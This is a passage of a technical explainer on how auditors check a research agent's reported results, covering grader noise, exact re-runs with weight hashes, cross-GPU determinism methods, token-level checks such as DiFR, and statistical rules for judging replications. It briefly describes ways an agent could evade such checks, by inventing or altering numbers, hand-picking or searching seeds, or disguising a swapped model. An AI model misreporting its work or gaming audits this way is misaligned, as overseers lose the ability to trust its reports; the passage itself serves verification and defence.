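Repeated grading reduces noise, with diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's data, a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. It took three calls to match that majority 90% of the time and 11 to match it 95% of the time. On the questions with the most disagreement, 50 calls were not enough to reach 95%. Repeating the grading only on those questions would save most of the cost.

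Asking a grader to vote repeatedly does little to reduce bias because it tends to make the same mistake each time. Yang and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen models, so five votes contained little more information than one.

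Using several graders can reduce bias if they make different mistakes, but their mistakes are often too similar. Yang and colleagues found that mixed groups of graders were less accurate than they would have been if their errors had been independent. Schwinn and colleagues found that graders agreed almost unanimously about some kinds of request but were still mostly wrong. On answers that all the other graders misjudged, three graders were each right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

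Disagreement between graders can still help an auditor find ambiguous answers that a person should read. But the auditor can't estimate the correction for grader error from those answers alone, because the grader probably makes more errors on them than on the rest. For that, the auditor needs labels for a random sample of all the answers, including those on which every grader agreed.

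## Checking that a re-run matches exactly

An auditor who regrades answers or trains with a new seed has to judge how much difference is acceptable. A same-seed re-run avoids that judgement if it reproduces every bit. The agent publishes a hash of its trained weights, which is a short code computed from the file, and the auditor compares it with the hash of the re-run's weights. The usual hash function, SHA-256, gives a 32-byte code for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code, so if the hashes match, the weights do too. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the agent's model to make this check.

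An auditor can learn very little from a hash mismatch, because the hashes are unrelated whether the weights differ by one rounding error or come from an entirely different model. The check is therefore useful only if honest runs always match, and they usually don't when the auditor has a different type of GPU, because of differences in rounding.

The cheapest solution is to rent the same type of hardware that the original run used. With deterministic settings and pinned software, the auditor may then only have to compare hashes. Auditors without matching hardware need one of several more complicated methods.

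### A log of rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues call their method for matching runs on different GPUs "optimistic verifiable training". It is optimistic because a client accepts the trained model unless an auditor repeats the training and challenges the result. They had in mind a client company that pays a service to train its model, but a research agent could take the service's place.

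The trainer computes in a 64-bit format and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. If two GPUs add numbers in different orders, their results differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit format, so rounding usually removes the difference. It fails when a result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because the two GPUs' results can then round in opposite directions, and the difference spreads through the rest of the training. With rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3.

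The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded each number, and the auditor copies that direction, here rounding 2.5001 down to 2. Copying every direction would create new errors, though. If the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1. To prevent this, the trainer logs a direction only when the number is further than a set threshold from its rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore".

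With these logs, the researchers got identical models on every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and when training a small image classifier from scratch. Without the logs, the runs diverged even with 64-bit arithmetic and rounding. Each training step took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The baseline seems to omit only the rounding and disk writing, so 64-bit arithmetic may add a further slowdown.

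Each GPT-2 step produced about 18 to 20 megabytes of compressed logs, so one pass over the study's 1.1 million training tokens would produce about 40 gigabytes. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which log entries those will be.

The researchers also found that the same seed can give different random numbers on different GPUs. PyTorch's generator gave the same numbers on five types of GPU when asked for up to 40,960 at once, but at 40,961 one GPU gave different numbers. They fixed this by requesting the numbers in smaller blocks. An auditor who missed the problem would see a mismatch that rounding didn't cause.

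The method has so far worked only on small models, with one GPU per run. It also assumes that differences between GPUs stay within the threshold, which held in the tests but isn't guaranteed for every operation.

### Finding the first difference

After two training runs diverge, their later checkpoints usually differ too. To find out what went wrong, the auditor needs the first difference.

Srivastava and colleagues find the first mismatched checkpoint with a Merkle tree. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints at the same intervals. They then hash the resulting codes together in pairs, and repeat this until a single code, the root, remains. If the two roots match, all the checkpoints match. If not, the two sides compare the codes one level down. If the left codes differ, the first mismatch is in the first half of the run; otherwise it is in the second half. With 1,024 checkpoints,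 ten such comparisons identify the last checkpoint that matches and the first that doesn't. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between them.

The trainer has to publish the root before the dispute begins. Every code revealed later must be consistent with that root, so the trainer can't invent new checkpoints to fit the auditor's findings.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) assumes that two or more parties have run the same training and that a referee with little computing power has to decide between them. Repeating even one training step of a large model may be too much for the referee, so the system narrows the dispute to a single operation.

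Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each party keeps 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares the hashes and finds the first interval of 400 steps that ends differently. Both parties repeat that interval and hash their weights every 20 steps, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They repeat those 20 and hash after each one, which leaves a single step. In general, with N checkpoints at each level, the parties repeat a fraction

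1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the run, or about 5.3% for N = 20. More checkpoints mean less repetition but more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Arun and colleagues estimate a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100.

Each party then lists the operations in the disputed step, such as matrix multiplications, in an agreed order, with a hash of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs. If the operations themselves differ, the model's specification shows which is right. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them to an earlier operation or to the starting checkpoint, which both parties agree on. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs that operation itself. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

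The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one party is honest, but accepts a wrong result if all the parties are wrong. The parties should therefore be unlikely to fail together. Arun and colleagues mention sharing a data centre as one risk, so two copies of a research agent running in the same data centre would be a poor choice.

### Operations with a fixed order

Narrowing a dispute requires honest parties to get identical results on different hardware. Arun and colleagues achieve this without logs by using the RepOps library, which does the arithmetic in the same order on every GPU. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but always adds the terms of each entry in the same order.

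A fixed order isn't quite enough, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other hardware differences that RepOps has to remove. Some chips round once when they compute a × b + c and others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. RepOps makes every chip follow a single convention, usually the least capable chip's. It also computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the sequence doesn't depend on the hardware.

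The table shows how much longer RepOps took than ordinary PyTorch in the tests by Arun and colleagues. Both ran in 32-bit arithmetic on one NVIDIA GPU.

| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
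| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA) |

The last row is closest to what a research agent might do. A two-hour LoRA run would take about four and a half hours. Researchers often fine-tune in 16 bits, which takes about half as long as 32, so the slowdown from ordinary practice could be more than fourfold. That is still practical for a short run. A cryptographic proof would let an auditor check a result without repeating the work, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation.

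Donaghy and colleagues later used RepOps on a much larger scale, to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on 400 billion tokens. The training took about four weeks on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on one NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare its hash with the published one. The team had to restart the run several times after technical problems, and each time they checked the hashes of the repeated steps against the earlier ones.

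This took about five times as much compute as optimised PyTorch. On eight GPUs, the reproducible 16-bit version was 12 times slower than PyTorch, so the team changed the experiment to train mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, which was 6.8 times slower. By the end, the training loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a comparable 16-bit run. An agent that changes the number format to make a result exactly checkable may therefore get a different result, and would need to use that format for the whole study.

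Judging by the speed measured on eight GPUs, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay all 80,957 steps of the run. So Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. A fine-tuning run on a few million tokens is small enough that one auditor could repeat all of it.

Hashing also took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step in this run. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce this time by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the smaller product. Someone who wanted to alter the weights without changing this hash would have to alter many of them, and a program that runs alongside the training repeats randomly chosen steps to catch such changes. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the whole system increased training time by at most 19%. In its practical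 form, the system relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with that program.

### Avoiding rounding altogether

If a sum involves no rounding, adding its terms in a different order doesn't change the result, so the hardware can use whichever order is fastest. *CertiSum* (2026) applies this idea to training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The products of such short numbers have few digits, so a 32-bit total can often hold their sum exactly. The method identifies the sums where this is guaranteed and uses exact kernels for the rest. Training gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and when the work was divided among GPUs in different ways.

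*CertiSum* reports that this was often faster than ordinary training in BF16. But 4-bit arithmetic is normally faster than 16-bit, so the comparison doesn't show how much exactness slows training. Like the 8-bit run, this approach requires the agent to use an unusually coarse format from the start.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) converts trained models to use whole numbers, which computers add exactly unless the total becomes too large to store. A small Qwen model gave the same output hash on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor, and a larger model gave the same hash on six machines as on one. The method covers generating answers but not training. The converted model may behave slightly differently from the original, so the agent would have to run its experiment on the converted version.

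### Simulating the GPU's arithmetic

All these approaches require the agent to prepare before the original run. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to let an auditor check a run that used ordinary, fast kernels. The auditor needs to know only which type of GPU the agent used, and imitates that GPU's arithmetic on a CPU.

Most of a language model's arithmetic takes place in Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply small blocks of matrices. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how they add up the products, so researchers worked it out from carefully chosen inputs. In one test, they combined very large products that cancel to zero with some tiny ones. If the GPU adds the large products together first, they cancel and the tiny ones remain. If it adds tiny products along with the large ones before they cancel, some of the tiny ones are lost. By trying different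 groups, the researchers found that NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs add 16 products in two steps, first the running total and eight products, then the other eight. The newer Hopper GPUs add all 16 at once. Both cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

The introduction to *Hawkeye* claims a 100% success rate on 4096 × 4096 matrices, but the results section reports exact matches for all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices and mentions the larger size only when giving running times. The evidence for small blocks is strong. But a large multiplication combines many blocks, and the simulation must combine them in the same order as the agent's software did. Tests on single blocks can't confirm that it does. The paper also opens with an example in which an A100 and an L40S give different answers, but later finds that these two designs add numbers in the same way.

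Speed is a more serious obstacle. One 4096 × 4096 multiplication took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple processor, which works out to about five seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking 400 answers of 300 tokens each would take about a week, and fully fine-tuning the model on a million tokens would take almost six months. Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to do this only once and that faster versions are possible. They haven't yet built the simulation into any complete model, and they say attention requires more reverse engineering. For now, the method is more realistic for checking a few operations whose inputs and outputs the agent saved.

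### Checking the tokens with one fast pass

An auditor who has the trained model's weights may only want to know whether the agent's 400 answers came from that model. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR for this. It allows small numerical differences rather than requiring an exact match, but it uses the sampling seed to strictly limit other differences.

Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to every logit and picking the highest total. The temperature scales the random numbers, and the seed determines them. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the model should have picked. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the tokens.

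For each position, the auditor calculates

margin = (highest total) − (total of the reported token).

If the reported token has the highest total, the margin is zero. Suppose the auditor's totals are 3.43 for "truthful" and 3.42 for "honest", and the agent's text contains "honest". The margin is then 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. If "honest" had a total of 1.40, the margin would be 2.03, which would be hard to explain by rounding. Because the auditor always continues from the reported text, one flipped token doesn't make the rest of the answer diverge.

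The auditor averages the margins over many tokens and compares the average with those from set-ups known to be honest. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and considered only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. With 300 tokens, the test detected weights secretly compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results for earlier text in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In the running example, 400 answers of 100 tokens each would give 40,000 tokens, enough to detect any of these changes if it affected all the answers.

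The results were weaker for the largest model when the honest set-ups included different GPUs. In that case, DiFR's standard score failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that made 1% of tokens a random choice between the top two. The researchers could detect both by giving more weight to rare large margins. They also left one honest set-up out of the main results for this model, because its margins were about as large as those from the 8-bit change. An auditor must also decide which set-ups count as acceptable, and that decision affects what the test can detect.

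A simpler test measures the probability the model assigns to the reported tokens, without using the seed. It needs about five to ten times as many tokens as DiFR to detect some changes, and an adversary can defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model so that its tokens looked as probable as the original's, this test did little better than chance, while DiFR still worked.

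They also tested a more sensitive version that compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but the agent has to save the activations during the original run. It can't show that the model generated the text, because an agent could write any text and compute matching activations for it.

DiFR is the most practical of these methods for checking answers, because it works with existing software and adds no overhead to the original run. At temperature zero, it doesn't need a seed. An auditor could also use it to check an open-weight grader's replies. It doesn't check training, and outsiders can't use it on a model whose weights are secret.

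At other temperatures, the agent must not be free to choose the seeds. Otherwise, it could try seeds until the model gave an honest reply and report only that seed, and the answer would pass the check. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the seeds in advance, for example by using each prompt's number as its seed.

### What a match proves

An exact match proves that the stated computation gives the reported weights or answers. This rules out made-up numbers, undeclared training examples and a model swapped for another after training. It doesn't rule out a lucky or hand-picked seed, because the re-run uses the same seed.

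Srivastava and colleagues considered whether a dishonest trainer could steer the result by choosing rounding directions. This would work only where the auditor's number is near a rounding boundary, so the trainer would have little control. In their tests, models trained on different GPUs differed by 1.1 on a measure of distance between weights, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in a different order. An agent that wants a favorable result would therefore gain far more from trying different seeds than from choosing rounding directions.

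An exact re-run also repeats the grader's mistakes and any bugs in the training code. An early version of Donaghy and colleagues' run had a bug in the attention code that set part of the gradient to zero. A replay of any step with that code would have matched perfectly. The team found the bug only because someone investigated why the gradients kept slowly growing.

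## Deciding whether two noisy results agree

A re-run with a new seed will rarely give exactly the reported number, so the auditor needs a rule for how large a difference still counts as agreement. The choice of rule can decide the verdict. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested claims from 164 papers and judged the outcomes by 13 rules. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the rules, partly because some rules suited only some of the papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* applied five rules to 97 positive findings. Thirteen findings passed all five and 21 failed all five, so the verdict on the other 63 depended on the rule.

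### Direction, significance and fixed percentages

The most lenient rule in common use requires only that both effects have the same direction. In the running example, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 30% to 20%, so any re-run below 30% would agree with the report. A re-run at 29.5% would count, even though almost all the improvement has disappeared. If the training did nothing, about half the re-runs would still be below 30%.

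A stricter rule requires both results to be statistically significant in the same direction. Whether two results meet it depends heavily on how noisy the experiments are. With the single-run standard deviation of 5.4 points calculated earlier, a fall must exceed 10.6 points to be significant, even if the auditor treats the 30% baseline as exact. If the training really lowers the rate by ten points, one run has a 46% chance of passing that threshold, and two runs have only a 21% chance of both passing. The agent's own ten-point fall doesn't pass, so no re-run could agree with it under this rule. Yet an agent that counted only the noise from sampling answers and ignored the variation between seeds would call the same fall highly significant.

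Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, show the problem with counting two results as agreeing only when both are significant. They examined a well-known project that repeated 100 psychology studies. News reports focused on the finding that only 36% of the studies were significant both times. Leek and colleagues took 73 of the studies, assumed that every original effect was exactly right, and simulated 100 perfect repeats of the set. The share of significant results ranged from 66% to 89%, so even perfect work would have produced apparent failures. The rule can also be too lenient. With enough data, a fall of 20 points and a fall of 3 points are both significant, but they hardly support the same claim.

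The common rule of accepting a re-run within a fixed percentage of the reported value, such as 10%, ignores how much scores vary between runs. If the reported value is 20%, the re-run must fall between 18% and 22%, but two runs of the same experiment, each with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, would be that close only about 21% of the time. For a benchmark whose score barely varies between runs, the same rule would accept a real discrepancy. The outcome also depends on whether the agent reports deceptive or honest answers. A re-run with 26% deceptive answers fails because it is 30% above the reported 20%. The same re-run passes if the agent reports honest answers, because 74% is only 7.5% below the reported 80%.

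### The prediction interval

A prediction interval gives the range in which a new result should fall if only chance differs between the runs. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) explains that it has to include the new study's own sampling error as well as the uncertainty about the average, which is all a confidence interval describes. If an auditor checked whether one re-run fell inside the 95% confidence interval around one reported run, they would reject about 17% of honest reports, not 5%, because the re-run is as noisy as the report.

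Suppose the agent reports the average of m runs, the auditor averages n re-runs, and a single run has a standard deviation of s. The 95% prediction interval for the auditor's average is

reported average ± 1.96 · s · √(1/m + 1/n).

*Prediction Interval* (Spence and Stanley, 2016) derives versions for means, correlations and standardised differences, including when the re-run and the original differ in size. The table applies the formula to the running example. The last column shows how much wider the interval becomes if the auditor has to estimate s from the same runs and the estimate is also 5.4 points.

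| Reported runs | Re-runs | Interval, s known | Interval, s estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±15.0 | not possible |
| 1 | 5 | ±11.6 | ±16.4 |
| 1 | 20 | ±10.8 | ±11.6 |
| 5 | 5 | ±6.7 | ±7.9 |

With one original run and one re-run, the interval around the reported 20% is 5% to 35%, so a re-run result of 30%, the rate before any training, would not refute the report. With five of each, the interval narrows to about 13% to 27%, and an average of 30% across the re-runs would refute the report.

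If the agent reported only one run, the auditor can't make up for it with more re-runs. With five re-runs the interval is almost 12 points either way, and no number of re-runs can bring it below 10.6. An auditor could train a thousand models, find an average of exactly 30%, and still be unable to rule out that the agent had one lucky run. That would show that the training doesn't work, but not whether the agent reported its result honestly.

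van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found the same limit in calculations modelled on social-science data. When the original study had 97 participants and the repeat had 10,000, the prediction-interval rule could still declare success up to 40% of the time although the true effects differed. They conclude that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information for a verdict.

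The multiplier of 1.96 is correct only if the auditor already knows s. An s estimated from a few runs may be too low by chance, so the auditor has to use a larger multiplier from the t distribution. The correction can reverse a verdict. The five re-runs described earlier averaged 24.8% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With 1.96, a single further run should fall between 20.7% and 28.9%, so the reported 20% looks wrong. With the correct multiplier for five runs, 2.78, the range is 18.9% to 30.7%, which includes the reported 20%.

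When Leek and colleagues applied prediction intervals to the psychology project, 70 of 92 repeats fell inside their intervals, two fell above and 20 fell below. Chance alone would put about two below. Even allowing for noise, then, something was wrong with a sizeable minority of the findings, or the repeats differed from the originals in ways that mattered.

### How noisy agents' scores are

The interval is accurate only if s is, and researchers often haven't measured s. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured it for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three models with two scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on a benchmark of 500 software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage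 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the prediction interval for the difference between two single runs is ±4.2 points. An improvement of two or three points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become better.

The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature zero, both runs began with the same 93 tokens, but then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then used different search commands, and one run put its change in the wrong place and failed while the other solved the problem.

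Total scores hide most of the variation in results on individual problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results were mixed on about 37% of the problems. Its total score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because gains on some problems cancelled losses on others. An auditor who required agreement on every problem would reject almost any honest report about such an agent.

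Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level, detecting a two-point difference between agents with 80% probability takes nine runs of each agent. A one-point difference takes 36 runs each, and a five-point difference takes two. These numbers assume that the researcher knows the standard deviation. If the researcher instead estimates it from the four runs in the five-point case and gets 1.5 points, the gap must exceed about 6.5 points to be significant, so two runs each are too few. The calculation also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Eleven of the 12 combinations passed a test for this, though ten runs are too few for the test to reveal much. The assumption would clearly fail for the all-or-nothing cheating described earlier.

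Small test sets also make the usual error bars unreliable. These bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent measurements are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using them in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often the error bars contained the true rate. Bars meant to contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gives no deceptive answers to 20 prompts, the usual formula gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never deceives.

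Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is an older formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian calculation. For zero deceptive answers out of 20, both give an upper limit of about 16%. For 80 out of 400, switching from the usual interval to Wilson's makes little difference, moving the range from 16.1%–23.9% to 16.4%–24.2%.

Related prompts also make error bars too narrow. Suppose the 400 prompts were 40 scenarios with ten rewordings each, and answers within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2. The standard error would be 3.3 points instead of 2.0. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also fails on small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals at every size they tried.

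These formulas leave out seed variance, so an auditor who used Wilson intervals to compare two training runs would still badly underestimate how much the runs can differ.

### Why a noisy re-run passes

If an auditor counts two results as agreeing whenever they are "not significantly different", a smaller re-run is more likely to confirm a wrong result. Suppose an agent reports an average rate of 20% over 20 seeds, but its script was faulty and the true average after training is 30%. An auditor who also trains 20 models will almost certainly find a significant difference. If the auditor trains only one model, the report has about a 56% chance of passing with 400 prompts and about an 80% chance with 40.

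The prediction-interval rule has the same weakness. Van Aert and colleagues note that, for one original result and one repeat, the rule is equivalent to a standard test for a difference. A re-run outside the interval is evidence against the report, but a re-run inside it means only that the auditor failed to refute the report, perhaps because the interval was 30 points wide.

This matters especially for claims that something did not happen, such as "the new training did not make the model more willing to help with harmful requests". Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, studied 15 such findings from the cancer biology project. The project had counted a repeat as successful if neither the original nor the repeat was statistically significant, and 11 of the 15 passed. Pawel and colleagues point out that researchers could nearly always meet this criterion by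 making the repeat small enough. Some pairs showed effects close to zero, but others showed large effects with too few samples to interpret.

### Equivalence tests and the choice of tolerance

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims agreement. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice. The results count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. To check this, the auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and sees whether all of it lies within the margin, which is the same as running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. A re-run that is too noisy fails because its interval is too wide to fit within the margin.

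Pawel and colleagues applied this test to the 15 null findings, and only 4 passed, even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations. For 11 to pass, the margin would have had to exceed 2 standard deviations, which would treat very large effects as absent.

But failing an equivalence test is not evidence that two results disagree, because there may be too few seeds to pass. With a margin of 5 points and five seeds on each side, the running example could never pass, because the confidence interval extends 5.6 points either way even if the two averages are identical. If the true averages were equal, about 20 seeds on each side would give an 80% chance of passing. No number of re-runs would be enough for a comparison with a single reported run.

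A margin that is too wide can also hide that an effect has disappeared. Van Aert and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 for correlations, so a true correlation of 0.1 in the original and zero in the repeat would count as equivalent. The margin therefore has to be smaller than the effect the agent claims.

Van Aert and colleagues describe the correspondence test, which combines a test for a difference with the equivalence test. If only the equivalence test succeeds, the results are equivalent. If only the difference test succeeds, they are different. If both succeed, the difference is real but too small to matter, and if neither does, the auditor has too little data to decide. This is the best of the rules for auditing agents because it doesn't force the auditor to give a pass or a fail when there is too little data.

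The auditor should base the margin on the decision that depends on the result. If a company would adopt the training for any fall of at least 5 points, a report of a 10-point fall could be wrong by 5 points without changing the decision, so 5 is a sensible margin. Noise determines how many runs the auditor needs to test the margin, but it shouldn't affect the margin itself. An auditor who widens the margin because the experiment is noisy is again approving reports for lack of evidence against them.

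For many safety claims, a repeat result is a problem only if it shows a smaller effect than the original. Leek and colleagues counted the two repeats with unexpectedly large effects as successes, and an auditor could likewise accept a larger fall in deception than the agent reported. But a broken grader can also produce an unexpectedly good result, so the auditor should check such a result before accepting it.

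The auditor should write down the margin, the direction and the value of s before the re-run. Pawel and colleagues say that margins chosen afterwards are controversial and want subject experts to set them in advance. *Replication studies considered harmful* (2018) notes that researchers who repeat software-engineering studies usually don't say what range of results would confirm the original. In machine learning, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed the target number and the tolerance before any agent began work.

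Sometimes the auditor can test a claim without the agent's reported number. Five re-runs averaging 24.8% deception, with s at 5.4 points, give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 28.8%. If the baseline is 30%, the training lowers deception by at least 1.2 points. The re-runs therefore support the claim that the training helps, but not that it helps by 5 points.

### Exact or statistical agreement

An exact check with the original seed and a statistical check with new seeds detect different faults.

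| Fault | Exact check | Statistical check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or altered number | Detects it | Detects it only if the number is far from the truth |
| Undeclared training data | Detects it | Detects it only if the data changed the result a lot |
| Lucky or hand-picked seed | Misses it | Can detect it with enough seeds |
| Bug in the shared code | Misses it | Misses it |
| Grader that misreads answers | Misses it | Misses it |
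| No fault, but different rounding | Raises a false alarm | Passes it |

An auditor who suspects false reporting needs the exact check. If an agent counted 88 deceptive answers but reported 80, the reported rate would be 20% instead of 22%. No practical number of new seeds could reveal a two-point change in one run, but anyone with the stored labels could find it by counting them.

An auditor who trusts the agent but doubts the finding needs to rerun the experiment with new seeds, because an exact match adds almost no evidence for the finding. Leek and colleagues make the same distinction in psychology between repeating an analysis and repeating an experiment.

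If new seeds confirm a finding, whether the agent really ran the experiment it described mostly doesn't matter for that finding. It does matter for the agent's other results, because an auditor usually re-runs a small share of an agent's work and relies on the rest. An agent that invented a number and happened to be right may have invented others that nobody checks. The exact check is evidence about the agent's reporting, so it bears on all the agent's results and not only the one re-run with new seeds.

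Most experiments have some parts that should match exactly and others that can't be expected to, so the auditor can require an exact match for the first and agreement within a margin for the rest. In the running example, recounting the 400 stored labels must give 80, and running the parser on the grader's stored replies must give the same labels. Both checks take almost no compute. If the agent used deterministic settings, repeating its training run on the same type of GPU must give the same weights. The auditor then trains several models with new seeds and checks whether their average falls within a margin of the reported result, fixed in advance.

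The exact checks should come first. If the labels don't add up to 80, the auditor has found a false or careless report without training anything, and a comparison with new seeds would start from the wrong number. If everything matches and the new seeds average 27%, the auditor knows that the agent did get 20% with its seed. The difference then comes from that seed or how the agent chose it, or from a change in set-up between the original run and the new ones.

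## How many re-runs to pay for

In the running example, an auditor who wants to check the training method has to train new models, and each one costs money. Training them one at a time and stopping as soon as the answer looks clear can save money, but with an ordinary significance test it makes false alarms far more common.

Suppose the training has no effect, so new models average 30% deceptive answers, the same as the untrained model. After each new model, the auditor tests whether the average so far differs significantly from 30% at the 5% level, and stops if it does. The table gives the chance of a false alarm at some point, assuming the rates follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation.

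| Models trained, with a test after each | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Every test is another chance for noise to produce a significant result, and with no limit on the number of models, a false alarm becomes practically certain. Van Meer and Koning (2025) explain in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* that the 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the data don't influence when the test is run. A research agent that keeps adding seeds until its result becomes significant has the same problem.

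One remedy is to set the number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. With five planned tests, Pocock's 1977 method requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time instead of 1.96, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. Other methods let the auditor test after every re-run without setting the number in advance.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. The test is easiest to follow when each re-run either passes or fails. Suppose a re-run passes if its deception rate is 27% or lower. With the single-run standard deviation of 5.4 points used earlier, a re-run passes about 90% of the time if the method truly averages 20% (a "sound" claim) and about 30% of the time if the method does nothing (an "unsound" claim).

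The evidence against the claim is the probability of the observed results if it is unsound, divided by their probability if it is sound. A failure has a probability of 0.7 in one case and 0.1 in the other, so each failure multiplies the evidence by 7. A pass has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, so each pass divides it by 3. After f failures and p passes,

evidence against the claim = 7^f / 3^p.

The auditor rejects the claim once the results so far are at least A times as likely for an unsound claim as for a sound one. The auditor is therefore at least A times as likely to reject an unsound claim as a sound one. To reject 95% of unsound claims and only 5% of sound ones, the auditor should set A to 0.95/0.05 = 19. By the same reasoning, the auditor accepts the claim once the results are at least 19 times as likely for a sound claim as for an unsound one.

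The auditor rejects a claim if its first two re-runs fail, which puts the evidence at 49, and accepts it if the first three pass, which puts the evidence at 1/27. About half of unsound claims fail their first two re-runs, and 73% of sound claims pass their first three. Mixed results take longer. After a pass and two failures, for example, the evidence is 16.3, so the auditor needs another re-run.

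A fixed-size test needs seven re-runs to keep both error rates below 5%, and rejects the claim if three or more fail. Even this test can stop early, after three failures or five passes, because further re-runs can't change the verdict. Summing over all possible sequences of results gives the following comparison.

| Test | Average re-runs, sound claim | Average re-runs, unsound claim | Sound claims rejected | Unsound claims accepted |
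|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Seven re-runs, stopping once the verdict is settled | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Always seven re-runs | 7 | 7 | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Wald's test saves about three re-runs per claim compared with always doing seven, but a fixed test can get much of that saving, with no new statistics, by stopping once the remaining re-runs can't change its verdict. Wald's test also has no maximum length, and about 8% of sound claims and 7% of unsound ones need more than seven re-runs under it.

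### E-values

Wald's test requires the auditor to set both limits in advance and to continue until the evidence reaches one of them. E-values allow the auditor to stop early if money runs out, or to continue after an unclear result.

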